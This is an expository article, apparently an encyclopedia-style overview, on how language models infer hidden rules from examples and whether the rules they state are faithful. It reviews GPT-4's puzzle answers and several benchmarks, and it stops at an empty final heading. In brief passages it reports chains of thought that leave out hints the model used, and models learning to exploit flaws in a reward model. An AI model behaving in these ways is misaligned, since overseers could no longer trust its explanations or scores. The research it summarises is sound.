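# How well large language models induce hidden rules from examples, and whether their stated rules are faithful

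## What a hidden-rule task asks for

In a hidden-rule task, a solver sees a few examples that all follow the same unstated rule and has to state the rule, apply it to another case, or both. Number sequences in school books are hidden-rule tasks, and so are Raven's progressive matrices, the arrays of patterned figures with one missing that psychologists have long used to test human intelligence. One of the best-known sets in AI research is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to make the same change to another grid.

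Researchers now give such puzzles to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to generate text by training on huge amounts of it. They want to see whether a model can infer a general rule from a few examples. A right answer is weaker evidence of this than one might expect, and a sequence of three numbers is enough to show most of the difficulty.

### Examples, rules and the sequence 1, 2, 4

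Suppose a designer picks a rule and shows a solver the first three numbers it gives, 1, 2 and 4. These numbers are the examples, and the designer's rule is the hidden rule. Any rule the solver gives in reply, whether in words, as a formula or as a program, is the stated rule.

Suppose the sequence is 1, 2, 4 and the designer's rule is doubling, so the next number is 8. A solver who noticed that the steps were "add 1" and "add 2" could just as well add 3 and write 7. Both rules fit all three numbers, so the solver cannot tell from the examples alone which one the designer used.

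Induction is finding a rule from examples, and application, which many papers call deduction, is using a rule on a case that was not among the examples. Someone who already knows that the rule is doubling can get from 4 to 8 without induction. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Inductive Reasoning for Large Language Models*, stress that induction, unlike deduction, can have several correct answers. For example, (−1)ⁿ and cos(nπ) both correctly describe the sequence −1, 1, −1, 1. They also distinguish asking for a sequence's general formula from asking for its next term, which they class as analogy because it goes from particular cases to another particular case.

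*MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests having a rule separately from getting an answer. Given the same examples, a model must either state the rule or give the output for a list it has not seen. One of the hidden rules turns a list [A, B, C] into [B+C, B+C, C], so [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7]. The paper defines a hidden rule as a function *f* such that *f*(*x*) = *y* for every example pair (*x*, *y*). In the toy sequence, *x* is a position and *y* is the number there, so *f*(1) = 1, *f*(2) = 2 and *f*(3) = 4. Doubling, *f*(*n*) = 2ⁿ⁻¹, and the rival rule, *f*(*n*) = 1 + *n*(*n*−1)/2, both fit these three positions, but doubling then gives 8 and 16 while the rival gives 7 and 11.

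### Four questions about one answer

A model given the sequence 1, 2, 4 might reply, "Add 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. The next number is 7." We can ask four separate questions about this reply.

- **Does the stated rule fit every example?** Yes. It gives 1, 2 and 4.
- **Does it predict new cases?** No. The hidden rule gives 8 at the next position, and the two rules never meet again.
- **Is it the intended rule, the one the designer had in mind?** No. It is an unintended rule, meaning one that fits the examples but is not the designer's.
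- **Does it describe what the model does?** As far as one answer can show, yes. The model said it would add 3, and it added 3.

Other replies to the same three numbers give other patterns of yes and no. The hidden rule in this table is still doubling.

| Stated rule | Model's own next number | Fits 1, 2, 4? | Predicts new cases? | Intended? | Agrees with the model's own number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
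| Double each time | 8 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Double each time | 7 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Add 1 each time | 8 | no | no | no | no |
| Add 1, then 2, then 4, then 7 | 8 | yes | 8, but then 15 instead of 16 | no | yes |

A test that checks only the next number would accept three of these replies, including the one whose rule does not fit the examples, and reject a reply that states the designer's rule perfectly. All four questions are about the stated rule, whereas a next-number test checks the model's answer, and either can be right when the other is wrong.

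Whether a rule counts as the "intended" one depends on what the task is meant to test. The rule "add up everything so far, then add 1" gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and agrees with doubling for ever, so the difference between the two rules doesn't matter for predicting this sequence. But if the sequence starts at 3, doubling gives 3, 6, 12, while the adding rule gives 3, 4, 8. The difference matters to a designer who wants to know whether the solver has grasped doubling, because the two ideas carry over differently to other problems.

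### Two meanings of "what the model does"

The last of the four questions covers both behavioural faithfulness, which is agreement between the rule a model states and the answers it gives, and process faithfulness, which is agreement between the stated rule and the computation that produced those answers. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction. There, an explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and "explanatorily" faithful if its steps match the model's internal mechanisms.

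A model that states "double each time" and then answers 8, 16 and 32 is behaviourally faithful, but it may not have doubled anything. The powers of two appear in order in many texts, so the model could have recalled the list. That would be a shortcut, a way of getting right answers without using the hidden rule, and the stated rule would then be a poor account of the process. Conversely, a model might double at each step but make one arithmetic error and write 8,182 after 4,096. Its stated rule would then describe the process correctly but disagree with one answer.

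Of the two kinds of faithfulness, behavioural faithfulness is much easier to test, because it only requires asking the model more questions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers on related inputs. In the toy case, an observer who has read "double each time" should be better at predicting what the model will write after 3, 6, 12 than one who has not.

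Process faithfulness is closer to what people usually mean when they ask whether an explanation is true. A 2020 definition by Jacovi and Goldberg requires an accurate account of the reasoning behind a prediction, and *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes it to models as an instruction. Checking that an account is accurate means examining or altering the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. Even if the account is accurate, the model may have guessed it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model's explanation could pass every behavioural test even if the model didn't draw on the real cause of its answer when writing it, as a good guess by an outsider could.

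### How a language model takes the test

A language model receives the examples as text. For grid puzzles this usually means replacing each colour with a digit from 0 to 9 and writing the grid out row by row. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave models puzzles in this form and asked for a rule in plain English and the finished grid. They sent each puzzle separately so that nothing carried over from one to the next. They also tried showing the grids as images. In other tests the model must take actions. In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, a text game by Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), the model reads accounts of earlier adventurers and has to work out which weapon defeats which guardian, then travel, buy the weapon and fight in the right order. In tests like this one, the harness also matters. This is the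 software that passes inputs to the model and may add memory or tools.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long series of steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Given 1, 2, 4, it might list the differences, try the ratios, and test two or three candidate rules before settling on one. The chain of thought is separate from the stated rule, which is part of the answer, as Beger and colleagues note of their own test. A single reply can therefore contain a chain of thought, a rule and a next item, and any two of these may disagree. The chain of thought is also not necessarily an accurate record of the model's computation. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), past studies found models using hints that their chains of thought left out, though a chain of thought tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer.

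The usual way to train such a model is reinforcement learning, in which the model's attempts are scored and it becomes more likely to produce what scored well. A verifier, a program that checks answers automatically, supplies the score. *What Broke & Why* (2026) contrasts this with scores from a second model trained on human preferences, which can handle open-ended requests but has flaws that the first model may learn to exploit. The Chinese company DeepSeek described the procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a program compared each final answer with the known one. Training then adjusted the model according to how far each attempt's reward was above or below the average for the 16, divided by their standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, and a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation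 about 0.43. Each right attempt then counts for about +1.73 and each wrong one for about −0.58. This example omits a separate reward for formatting the reply correctly.

DeepSeek deliberately put no constraint on the content of the reasoning. In a hidden-rule task where the verifier checks only the next number, an 8 that came from doubling therefore gets the same reward as an 8 that came from a lucky guess. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) observes that such verifiers also usually treat every answer that does not match as equally wrong. In the toy sequence, a reply of 7, which follows from a rule that fits, would get no more reward than a reply of 5,000.

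### Ways of scoring an answer

Most tests score the next item. The solver answers a new case, and a program compares the answer with the correct one. This takes little effort and leaves little room for dispute. For grids, the match normally has to be exact, so one wrong cell counts as a complete failure even if the solver had the rule and made a slip in applying it. A wrong rule can also give a right answer, but this becomes rarer as the number of new cases grows. The fourth reply in the table above gets one new case right and the next one wrong. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, therefore set ten test grids for every puzzle. The best average accuracy on single grids was about 63%, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If the solver may try again after a mistake, as in the text game, the tester also has to rule out success by trying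 everything. Zheng and colleagues do this by scoring how efficiently the model succeeds and capping attempts at the number that blind enumeration would need.

Another option is to compare the stated rule with a reference rule. This measures induction directly and works tolerably where rules have a standard form. But the same rule can be written in many ways, so a strict comparison would reject 2ⁿ⁻¹ when the reference is "double each time", or the equivalent cosine formula when the reference is (−1)ⁿ.

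People can recognise the same rule despite such differences in wording. Beger and colleagues sorted rules by hand into three classes: correct and intended, correct on the examples but unintended, and incorrect. Of the scoring methods here, human judgement best addresses whether a model found the intended rule, but it is slow and subjective. When four annotators independently labelled the same 192 rules, pairs agreed 84.8% of the time on average, so differences of a few percentage points between models on such labels deserve little weight. Another language model can do the judging instead, an option that Chen and colleagues include in their survey. Its verdicts need checking against people's, since it may accept a rule that reads well but fails on an example.

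The remaining method is to run the rule as a program, which either the solver or someone else writes. A computer can then apply it to every example and count the matches. Chen and colleagues call the share of examples that a rule gets right its observation coverage. "The number at position *n* is *n*" gives 1, 2, 3, so its coverage of 1, 2, 4 is two thirds. This is the most direct test of fit, and running the same program on new cases tests prediction as well. But the results can mislead. A program that just stores the three numbers and returns them has full coverage but contains no real rule, and only new cases will expose this. A sound rule can score zero because of a typo in the code. A program that passes every case may also use an idea the designer didn't have in mind.

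Running a rule as a program also doesn't show whether the model itself follows it. To find that out, a tester has to compare the model's own answers with the program's outputs case by case. Even full agreement would establish only behavioural faithfulness.

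## Whether a stated rule fits its examples: octal primes and letter symmetry

*A Perspective on Large Language Models, Intelligent Machines, and Knowledge Acquisition* (Cherkassky and Lee, 2024) prints GPT-4's full answers to twelve short mathematical questions, so readers can check in a minute or two whether a stated rule fits a puzzle's examples. The scores are out of date, since they come from an early 2024 version of the model (gpt-4-0125). The puzzles are still worth working through, partly because the answer key has some of the same faults as the answers.

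Six of the twelve questions are about arithmetic, and the other six call for induction from number sequences or from letters sorted into two groups. Cherkassky and Lee marked an answer correct only if the explanation was also right, and by that standard GPT-4 solved two of the six induction puzzles. To test whether the model understands abstract concepts, they asked several questions about each one. They argue that a person who understands a concept will typically get all of them right, and that mixed results suggest a lack of understanding.

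### Primes in an unknown base

One puzzle asks the solver to continue the sequence 2, 3, 5, 7, 13, 15, written in an unknown base. In base *b*, the digits run from 0 to *b* − 1, and the numeral 13 means one *b* plus three. In octal (base 8), 13 is what we normally write as 11.

The digit 7 appears, so *b* is at least 8. The four single-digit terms have the same value in every such base, while 13 means *b* + 3 and 15 means *b* + 5. In ordinary decimal numbers the sequence is therefore

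2, 3, 5, 7, *b* + 3, *b* + 5.

The sequence starts with the first four primes. If it continues through the primes without a gap, the fifth term must be 11, so *b* + 3 = 11 and *b* = 8. The sixth term fits this guess, because *b* + 5 is then 13, the next prime after 11. The next prime is 17, which is two eights and a one, so the next term is octal 21.

A slightly weaker rule, "all the terms are prime", does not determine the base, because it only requires *b* + 3 and *b* + 5 to be prime. The six terms fit base 8, which gives 11 and 13, but also base 14, which gives 17 and 19, and base 26, which gives 29 and 31. In base 14, though, the sequence jumps from 7 to 17 for no stated reason, and the rule does not specify which prime comes next. "Consecutive primes in base 8" leaves no jump unexplained and specifies the next term.

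GPT-4 wrote that the sequence looked like the primes until 15, which is not prime, and sensibly suggested that a different base might explain this. It then gave the highest digit as 5, although the sequence contains a 7, and started its search at base 6. After running some code, it wrote that base 6 has no digit 7 and started again from base 8, printing the decimal values of the whole sequence for every base up to 19. Four of the twelve rows are enough to show what this output contained.

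| Base | The sequence in decimal | All prime? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 | yes |
| 9 | 2, 3, 5, 7, 12, 14 | no |
| 10 | 2, 3, 5, 7, 13, 15 | no |
| 14 | 2, 3, 5, 7, 17, 19 | yes |

The answer is in the top row. GPT-4 chose base 10 instead, although it had earlier remarked that the primes stop at 15 in that base. Its stated reason was that the sequence in base 10 was exactly the same as the one in the question. This is true of any sequence, since reading a number in base 10 and writing it in base 10 changes nothing, so the match was no evidence for base 10. GPT-4 concluded that the pattern had nothing to do with bases and that it could not determine the next numbers, so it never stated a complete rule.

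Cherkassky and Lee underline two errors in this answer, the highest digit and the choice of base 10. GPT-4 did get the digit wrong, but it corrected that mistake before making the table, so the mistake can't have caused the wrong answer. The table's twelve rows were correct, and the model failed by choosing the wrong one.

GPT-4 answered correctly when the question gave the base. Told that 2, 3, 5, 7 were octal numbers, it identified them as primes, converted the next four primes to octal and answered 13, 15, 21, 23. In their main text, Cherkassky and Lee say the contrast indicates that GPT-4 "does not understand the concept of prime numbers", but in their supporting notes they make the milder claim that GPT-4 cannot combine two concepts, primes and bases, by reasoning.

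The milder claim agrees better with the transcript. GPT-4 correctly classified 15 as not prime, and its conversions were all correct, at least when it used code. The two puzzles also require different work, even though the full sequence is the same. Almost anyone who knows the primes will recognise 2, 3, 5, 7, and then only has to find the next primes and convert them. When the base is unknown, the solver has to search over bases and look for a pattern at the same time. A solver who understands primes could therefore solve one puzzle but not the other. Separating trouble with bases from trouble with searching would take many puzzles in many bases, rather than one pair.

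Applying a rule can also be hard when the rule is complicated. *Benchmarking Large Language Models with Integer Sequence Generation Tasks* (O'Malley, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) gave models the definitions of catalogued integer sequences and asked for programs to compute them, so the models didn't have to induce the rules. With up to four seconds of computing time, programs by OpenAI's o3 averaged about 74 out of 100 on recent sequences labelled easy in the catalogue and 30 on those labelled hard. Programs by GPT-5, added to the benchmark later, averaged 64 and 32.

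### Letters sorted by symmetry

Two of the puzzles sort capital letters into positive and negative examples. In one, B, C, D, E and K are positive and A, M and T are negative. Cherkassky and Lee based the rule on mirror symmetry. In a plain typeface, the lower half of each positive letter reflects the upper half, whereas the left half of each negative letter reflects the right.

GPT-4's rule was that positive letters contain curves and negative letters consist only of straight lines. This fits six of the eight examples. The positive letters B, C and D have curves, and the negative letters A, M and T have only straight lines. The other two positive letters, E and K, also have only straight lines, but GPT-4 listed them with B, C and D as letters that contain curves or rounded parts.

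In the other puzzle, A, T, O and W are positive and F, G, Z and N are negative. GPT-4 proposed that the positive letters can be drawn in one continuous stroke, without lifting the pen or retracing any part, and that the negative letters cannot. A result of Leonhard Euler's gives an exact test. A connected figure can be drawn this way only if at most two of its points have an odd number of lines leaving them. The letter A has four such points: its two feet, with one line each, and the two ends of its crossbar, where three lines meet. It therefore doesn't fit the proposed rule, although it is a positive example.

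| Letter | Given as | Points with an odd number of lines | One stroke possible? | Does GPT-4's rule fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | positive | 4 | no | no |
| T | positive | 4 | no | no |
| O | positive | 0 | yes | yes |
| W | positive | 2 | yes | yes |
| F | negative | 4 | no | yes |
| G | negative | 2 | yes | no |
| Z | negative | 2 | yes | no |
| N | negative | 2 | yes | no |

The rule fits three of the eight letters. It would fit four in a typeface whose G has a small spur at the corner. The reverse rule, with one-stroke letters as negatives, would fit five. GPT-4 also listed C among the positive letters, although C is not one of the examples in this puzzle. Cherkassky and Lee comment that GPT-4's rules are complex and do not explain the examples. The failure to explain the examples is more serious than the complexity, because a complex rule that fitted all eight letters could still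 have been the right one.

Cherkassky and Lee typed the letters as text, although their questions call them "letter images". GPT-4 therefore received the same codes it would get for letters in any sentence. Those codes carry no information about shape, so it could know the shape of an E only from its training. A person reading the same question can see the shapes, which makes the comparison with people unfair. GPT-4 may have failed because it was bad at finding the rule, or because it didn't have the facts about shape that the rule depends on. Its statement that E and K have curves suggests that missing or unused facts were at least part of the problem.

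*A blind spot for large language models* (2023) had already found some evidence of this. It tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on the symmetry of typed letters and strings such as H, O, OHIO and RADAR, and both models struggled with questions that would be relatively easy for most people. The researchers discussed the symmetry of the digits 1, 4 and 8 with GPT-4 until they felt it had everything it needed for at least part of the task, and then asked again.

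Newer models do much better with letter shapes in text. McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, gave models and people verbal instructions for building a mental image. In one example, the solver has to imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left and attach a J to the bottom, which makes an umbrella. Graders rated answers to 60 such items, 48 of them new, on a five-point scale. The 100 human participants averaged 2.85. Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.65, GPT-5 3.35 and o3 3.13, while the older GPT-4.1 averaged 2.12. Longer reasoning helped a lot, as GPT-5 averaged only 2.04 at its lowest reasoning setting. Letting o3 generate pictures along the way lowered its score to 2.77.

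This experiment did not require finding a rule, so we can't infer from it how these models would do on the symmetry puzzles. It does show that typed letters are no longer a barrier in themselves. If a current model wrote that K has curves, the typed input would explain the mistake less well than it did for GPT-4.

### The same check on the answer key

Three of the reference answers, and one of the marks, run into trouble when we check them in the same way.

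Cherkassky and Lee's rule for the sequence 67, 13, 73, 10, 83, 11, 97, 16, 101, 2, 103, 4 is that each prime is followed by the sum of its digits, so 67 gives 6 + 7 = 13. The rule fits all six pairs. GPT-4 recognized the primes but not the digit sums. It described the other numbers as the result of subtracting 54, subtracting 63, adding 3, adding 1 and so on. The two subtractions are right, since 67 − 54 = 13 and 73 − 63 = 10, but adding 3 to 83 does not give 11. If GPT-4 had kept subtracting, it would have found differences of 72, 81, 99 and 99. All of the differences are multiples of nine, which is a strong hint because a number minus its digit sum is always a multiple of nine. GPT-4 ended with 107 and 6, but the digit sum of 107 is 8.

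However, the digit-sum rule explains only every other term. The primes in the sequence are 67, 73, 83, 97, 101 and 103, omitting 71, 79 and 89. The sequence takes every second prime up to 97 and then the consecutive primes 101 and 103, so "the next prime" is right for only two of the five steps. Cherkassky and Lee do not mention the gaps, and they accept GPT-4's 107 as the correct next prime. Since the sequence has already skipped three primes, a solver has no particular reason to expect it to include 107.

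Under the symmetry rule, positive letters (B, C, D, E, K) have a horizontal mirror line and negative letters (A, M, T) have a vertical one. This fits all eight examples, but the rule must also predict new letters, as the question requires, and it classifies only U, V, W and Y of the remaining 18. H, I, O and X have both mirror lines, so they qualify as both positive and negative, and F, G, J, L, N, P, Q, R, S and Z have neither. We could repair the rule by calling a letter positive if it has a horizontal mirror line and negative otherwise, or by calling it negative if it has a vertical mirror line and positive otherwise. Both repairs fit every example, but they disagree about all 14 undecided letters. A rule that makes the letters from B to K in the alphabet positive also fits the examples, without any reference to shape.

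Cherkassky and Lee do not state the rule that separates A, T, O, W from F, G, Z, N, though they evidently mean that the first group is symmetric and the second is not. N and Z look the same after half a turn, but they have no mirror line, so the rule fits if "symmetric" means having one. It is still unclear whether the mirror line must be vertical. B, C, D, E and K have only a horizontal one, so they count as symmetric if any mirror line will do, but not if it must be vertical.

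One arithmetic problem is to find a rational number and an irrational number whose product is rational. (A rational number is a fraction of two whole numbers, and √2 is irrational.) GPT-4 replied that this was possible and offered ½ × √2, which is irrational, then multiplied that result by itself to get ½. This doesn't solve the problem, because both factors in the final product are irrational. Cherkassky and Lee correctly reject the example, but they also say that no such pair exists, which is wrong because zero is rational and 0 × √2 = 0. They would be right if the rational number *r* had to be nonzero, because if *r* × *x* is a rational number *s*, dividing by *r* shows that *x* = *s*/*r* is rational too.

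This matters for their argument because they pair the question with one about sums. GPT-4 had correctly answered that the *sum* of a rational and an irrational number is never rational, and they present its "wrong" answer about products as inconsistent with that. But "no" for sums and "yes" for products are both correct, and only GPT-4's explanation was wrong. Another pair of answers supports their argument better. When asked whether a negative rational plus a positive irrational could equal a negative rational number in a different base, GPT-4 answered yes, using −3 and √5 as its example, which does contradict its earlier answer about sums.

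Cherkassky and Lee marked a wrong answer from GPT-4 as correct, although marking it wrong would have helped their case. They had asked for 20 primes larger than 10 with an odd sum, which is impossible, since primes above 10 are all odd and 20 odd numbers have an even sum. GPT-4 first listed the primes from 11 to 89 and wrote that their sum was odd, when it is 946. It then replaced 89 with 2, which makes the sum 859 but breaks the condition that every prime be larger than 10.

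Even allowing for the errors in the key, GPT-4's letter rules fail whatever rule the designers had in mind. But two university researchers overlooked zero and three missing primes in a published paper, and hardly anyone would conclude that they don't understand numbers. That is a reason to be careful about what such errors prove.

### From wrong answers to a lack of understanding

Cherkassky and Lee report one answer per question from one model, GPT-4. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a second attempt could have gone differently. The answers still show that GPT-4 could confidently state a rule that its own examples contradict. Twelve answers can't establish how often it did this or whether other models do it.

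Their argument also needs a reason to treat a model's mixed answers differently from a person's. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) give one in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, and I think the case against GPT-4 would be much weaker without it.

They point out that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. An interpretation of a concept labels every possible case as valid or invalid, and they define a keystone as a minimal set of cases such that any *human* interpretation that labels all of them correctly is correct everywhere. A language model's misunderstandings may follow other patterns, so it could pass the keystone and still get the concept wrong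 elsewhere. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages in the Potemkin story.

They tested this with 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, the models still misclassified examples in a little over a quarter of the yes-or-no questions, which is 55% of the error rate expected from guessing. They also failed 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example. GPT-4's answer about products follows this pattern, since it defined rational and irrational numbers correctly and then gave an example that didn't fit the definitions.

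So a correct answer from a model is weaker evidence of understanding than the same answer from a person. By the same argument, if a model's errors don't follow human patterns, we can't infer from one error that it lacks a concept, the way we might with a student. Few people would convert a sequence correctly into twelve bases and then miss the row of primes at the top. The mixed results show that GPT-4 was unreliable in using what it knew about primes, but not that it knew nothing about them.

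Cherkassky and Lee have their own explanation for the correct answers, which is that GPT-4 drew them from its training data. This predicts that a model should do well on sequences it has met and badly on the rest. Ganeshan (2026), in *Where Induction Runs Out*, has data on this from three models, which saw the first 20 terms of a catalogued sequence, gave the next three and reported whether they recognised it. These are the results for the sequences with the most regular rules:

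| Model | Correct when it reported recognising the sequence | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 of 6 | 0 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 7 |
| GPT-4o | 4 of 11 | 4 of 9 |

Llama's results are what the training-data explanation predicts. Claude got more than half of the unfamiliar sequences right, and recognition made no clear difference to GPT-4o. The samples are small, each model had one try per sequence, and a model may wrongly report that it recognises a sequence. Still, the explanation looks true of some models and not of others, so it needs testing for each model and can't be assumed for GPT-4.

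### How often stated rules fail, and what newer models do

Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, ran this check on a much larger scale. They showed five models 724 series of five numbers and asked them to describe the regularity in one sentence. Some series were arithmetic, such as 8, 9, 10, 11, 12. Others were arithmetic except for one number that was off by 1, such as 8, 10, 10, 11, 12, and others were random. They then used a separate call to o3 to judge whether each description was correct. For the altered and random series, the answer "this is random" also counted as a success. The table gives success rates in per cent.

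| Series | GPT-4.1 | o3 | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Arithmetic with one number off by 1 | 16 | 52 | 57 | 63 | 21 |
| Random | 8 | 52 | 43 | 31 | 0 |
| Random, when the prompt allowed "random" as an answer | 83 | 94 | 97 | 30 | 86 |

The altered series are most like the case of GPT-4's rule about curves, because a simple rule fits most of the examples but not all. The three reasoning models (o3, o4-mini and Gemini) did far better on these series than GPT-4.1 and Llama, but still failed on roughly four in ten or more. On the 100 random series, o3 labeled 28 as random and stated a rule for the other 72. o3 was also the judge, and in that role it rejected 48 of those 72 rules. It could evidently detect that many of its own rules didn't fit, but it gave them anyway.

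The last row suggests part of the reason. The original prompt asked the models to explain the regularity, which implies that there is one, and adding one sentence of permission raised four of the five scores sharply. Ganeshan saw something similar. The three models, when explicitly allowed to report that they had found no formula, did so for between 65% and 95% of the sequences that follow no simple recurrence. Many ill-fitting rules may therefore arise more because the prompt demands a rule than because the models can't check one. This would not explain GPT-4's letter rules, since those puzzles did have an answer. The exact percentages from Ishikawa and colleagues are also somewhat uncertain, because they chose o3 as judge after a trial on only 21 descriptions and acknowledge that its verdicts are imperfect.

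In a number game reported in *CogGym* (2026), the solver sees 15, 39 and 35 and judges whether 41 is likely to come from the same program. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 answered yes in all ten of their runs, giving the reason that all the numbers are odd. Only 18% of 11 people agreed that 41 was likely. The models' rule fits every example, so the disagreement is about which fitting rule to prefer. The researchers picked this item because models and people disagreed sharply on it, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

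The most recent models have also been tested on sequence puzzles with more strictly defined answers. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) keeps a puzzle only if it is "unquestionable", meaning that no rival rule that takes roughly as much information to write down continues the sequence differently. The letters a, b, b, c, c fail this requirement because "the *n*th letter *n* times" continues with c, "one a, then every letter twice" continues with d, and neither rule is much simpler.

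By this standard the octal puzzle is good, because the rival reading in base 14 needs an extra clause to exclude 11 and 13. The digit-sum sequence would probably fail, because nothing simple determines which prime follows 103. The B, C, D, E, K puzzle is not a sequence, but the same idea counts against it because its two repaired rules are equally short and disagree about 14 letters.

Like the octal puzzle, the new puzzles require a solver to know some things and work out others. One takes the first letter of each chemical symbol in order of atomic number, which gives H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F. Twelve models had to get all of the next five terms right, and Hernández-Orallo averaged three attempts. He measured difficulty in bits, based on the shortest hint that let a small reference model continue the sequence and the amount of working it then wrote. On the curve fitted to its results, GPT-5.6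 Sol solved more than two thirds of puzzles up to about 129 bits and fewer than a third beyond about 190. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 69 and 105. The models tended to fail on puzzles that took many steps of working out and little recall. The test used 51 puzzles, few of them very hard, and scored only the continuations, so it does not measure how often a model's stated rule would have fitted the terms it was shown.

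## Number puzzles in unfamiliar notation

In the octal-primes puzzle, GPT-4 had to find a base and a pattern at the same time. Some linguistics competition puzzles require something similar, using number words from a language the solver doesn't know. Researchers have changed one feature of these puzzles at a time to try to see which part models fail at.

### Finding the code and the pattern together

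Suppose an invented language has the number words *mu*, *ta*, *so* and *pel*, and a puzzle gives five numbers in order:

*mu*, *ta*, *so*, *pel ta*, *ta pel so*.

The solver has to find both a code (what the words mean and how they combine) and a pattern (how each number leads to the next). A solver who already knew the code could translate the words and search only for the pattern. When both are unknown, ten plausible codes and ten plausible patterns make a hundred pairs to consider.

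The puzzle is still solvable because a guess about the pattern gives values for the words, which can then be checked. If the pattern is doubling and *mu* is 1, then *ta* is 2, *so* is 4 and *pel ta* is 8. If the two words in *pel ta* are added, *pel* is 6. In English, a number before "hundred" multiplies it and a number after it is added. If *pel* works the same way, the fifth number, *ta pel so*, is 2 × 6 + 4 = 16, as doubling requires, which supports the guess.

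The earlier rival to doubling, 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, makes *pel* 5. *Ta pel so* would then be 2 × 5 + 4 = 14, but the fifth number should be 11. All five numbers fit again if the solver assumes that the words are always added, because *ta pel so* is then 2 + 5 + 4 = 11. Most people would still choose doubling, because they know roughly how number words work and "two five four" would be a strange name for eleven. A translation of *so pel* would settle the matter, since it is 24 under doubling and 9 under the additive rival.

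### Ten olympiad puzzles in matched versions

Real languages also leave arithmetic implicit in their number words. The French for 29, *vingt-neuf*, means 20 + 9, the Bengali *untirīsh* means 30 − 1, and speakers of Birom express it as 2 × 12 + 5. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) tests how models handle this using problems from linguistics olympiads, contests in which secondary school students work out the rules of unfamiliar languages.

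Bhattacharya and colleagues found 23 number-system problems in two public collections and kept ten, each from a different language, that they could put into a standard form. Three came from the International Linguistics Olympiad and seven from the UK's national contest. The bases range from 5, in Gumatj and Waorani, to 24, in Umbu-Ungu. They removed sound changes, so that each part of a number word always looked the same, and replaced the parts with single letters or made-up words. They then wrote each puzzle in several versions that differ only in how they show the arithmetic. Here is one line of a puzzle from Drehu, a language of New Caledonia.

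| Version | The line for 31 |
|---|---|
| Implicit operators | masaad pagig nge masaad opbob = 31 |
| Familiar symbols | (masaad × pagig) + masaad + opbob = 31 |
| Unfamiliar symbols | (masaad β pagig) α masaad α opbob = 31 |
| Unfamiliar words | (masaad hibcat pagig) xebrut masaad xebrut opbob = 31 |

In this code, *masaad* is 1, *pagig* is 20 and *opbob* is 10. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-mini and a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, tried every version of every puzzle five times, giving 50 answers per version for each model.

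Performance fell most when the familiar symbols were removed. With + and ×, o1-mini performed at ceiling, and both models did significantly better than on the implicit version. Unfamiliar symbols did not reliably improve performance. When the operators were unfamiliar words among other made-up words, o1-mini did worse on average than with no operators, and the DeepSeek model did no better. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite earlier work in which people also found such puzzles harder when an unfamiliar word marked the operation, perhaps because it is hard to tell the operators from the numbers.

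They also gave o1-mini hints. On the implicit puzzles written in single letters, it did significantly better when the prompt named the language or the base. Explaining that number words may contain hidden additions and multiplications helped less than naming the language. Since these puzzles contained none of the language's real words, the name could help only if o1-mini had already learned something about how that language forms its numbers. On the versions that spelled out the operators, the extra information lowered average performance.

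Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that models, unlike people, seem to lack the notion that a number word has an unstated structure. The Drehu puzzle suggests a more modest explanation, that a model could have the general notion of a hidden operation and still fail to find the right one. In the puzzle's implicit version, *masaad pagig* means 1 × 20 but *masaad opbob* means 1 + 10, so the solver has to work out which adjacent words multiply and which add. When the + and × signs are shown, only ordinary algebra remains. If models lacked the notion itself, the hint that explained it should have helped more than the hint that named the language.

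The results with unfamiliar symbols support the original explanation better. The symbols show where each operation occurs and which operations are the same. This is more information than the implicit version gives, but the models still made little use of it.

The comparison with people is weak, however, because Bhattacharya and colleagues report no human scores on their rewritten puzzles and acknowledge that an average person might not solve them. The Drehu example as printed also lacks information needed to solve it. Solvers must find the value of *innops pagig nge innops opbob*, but *innops* doesn't appear in any of the three lines that come with values. The answer is 73 if *innops* means 3 and 94 if it means 4. The original olympiad problem gave ten numbers, which were enough to determine the word's meaning.

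### Whether an unusual base is the obstacle

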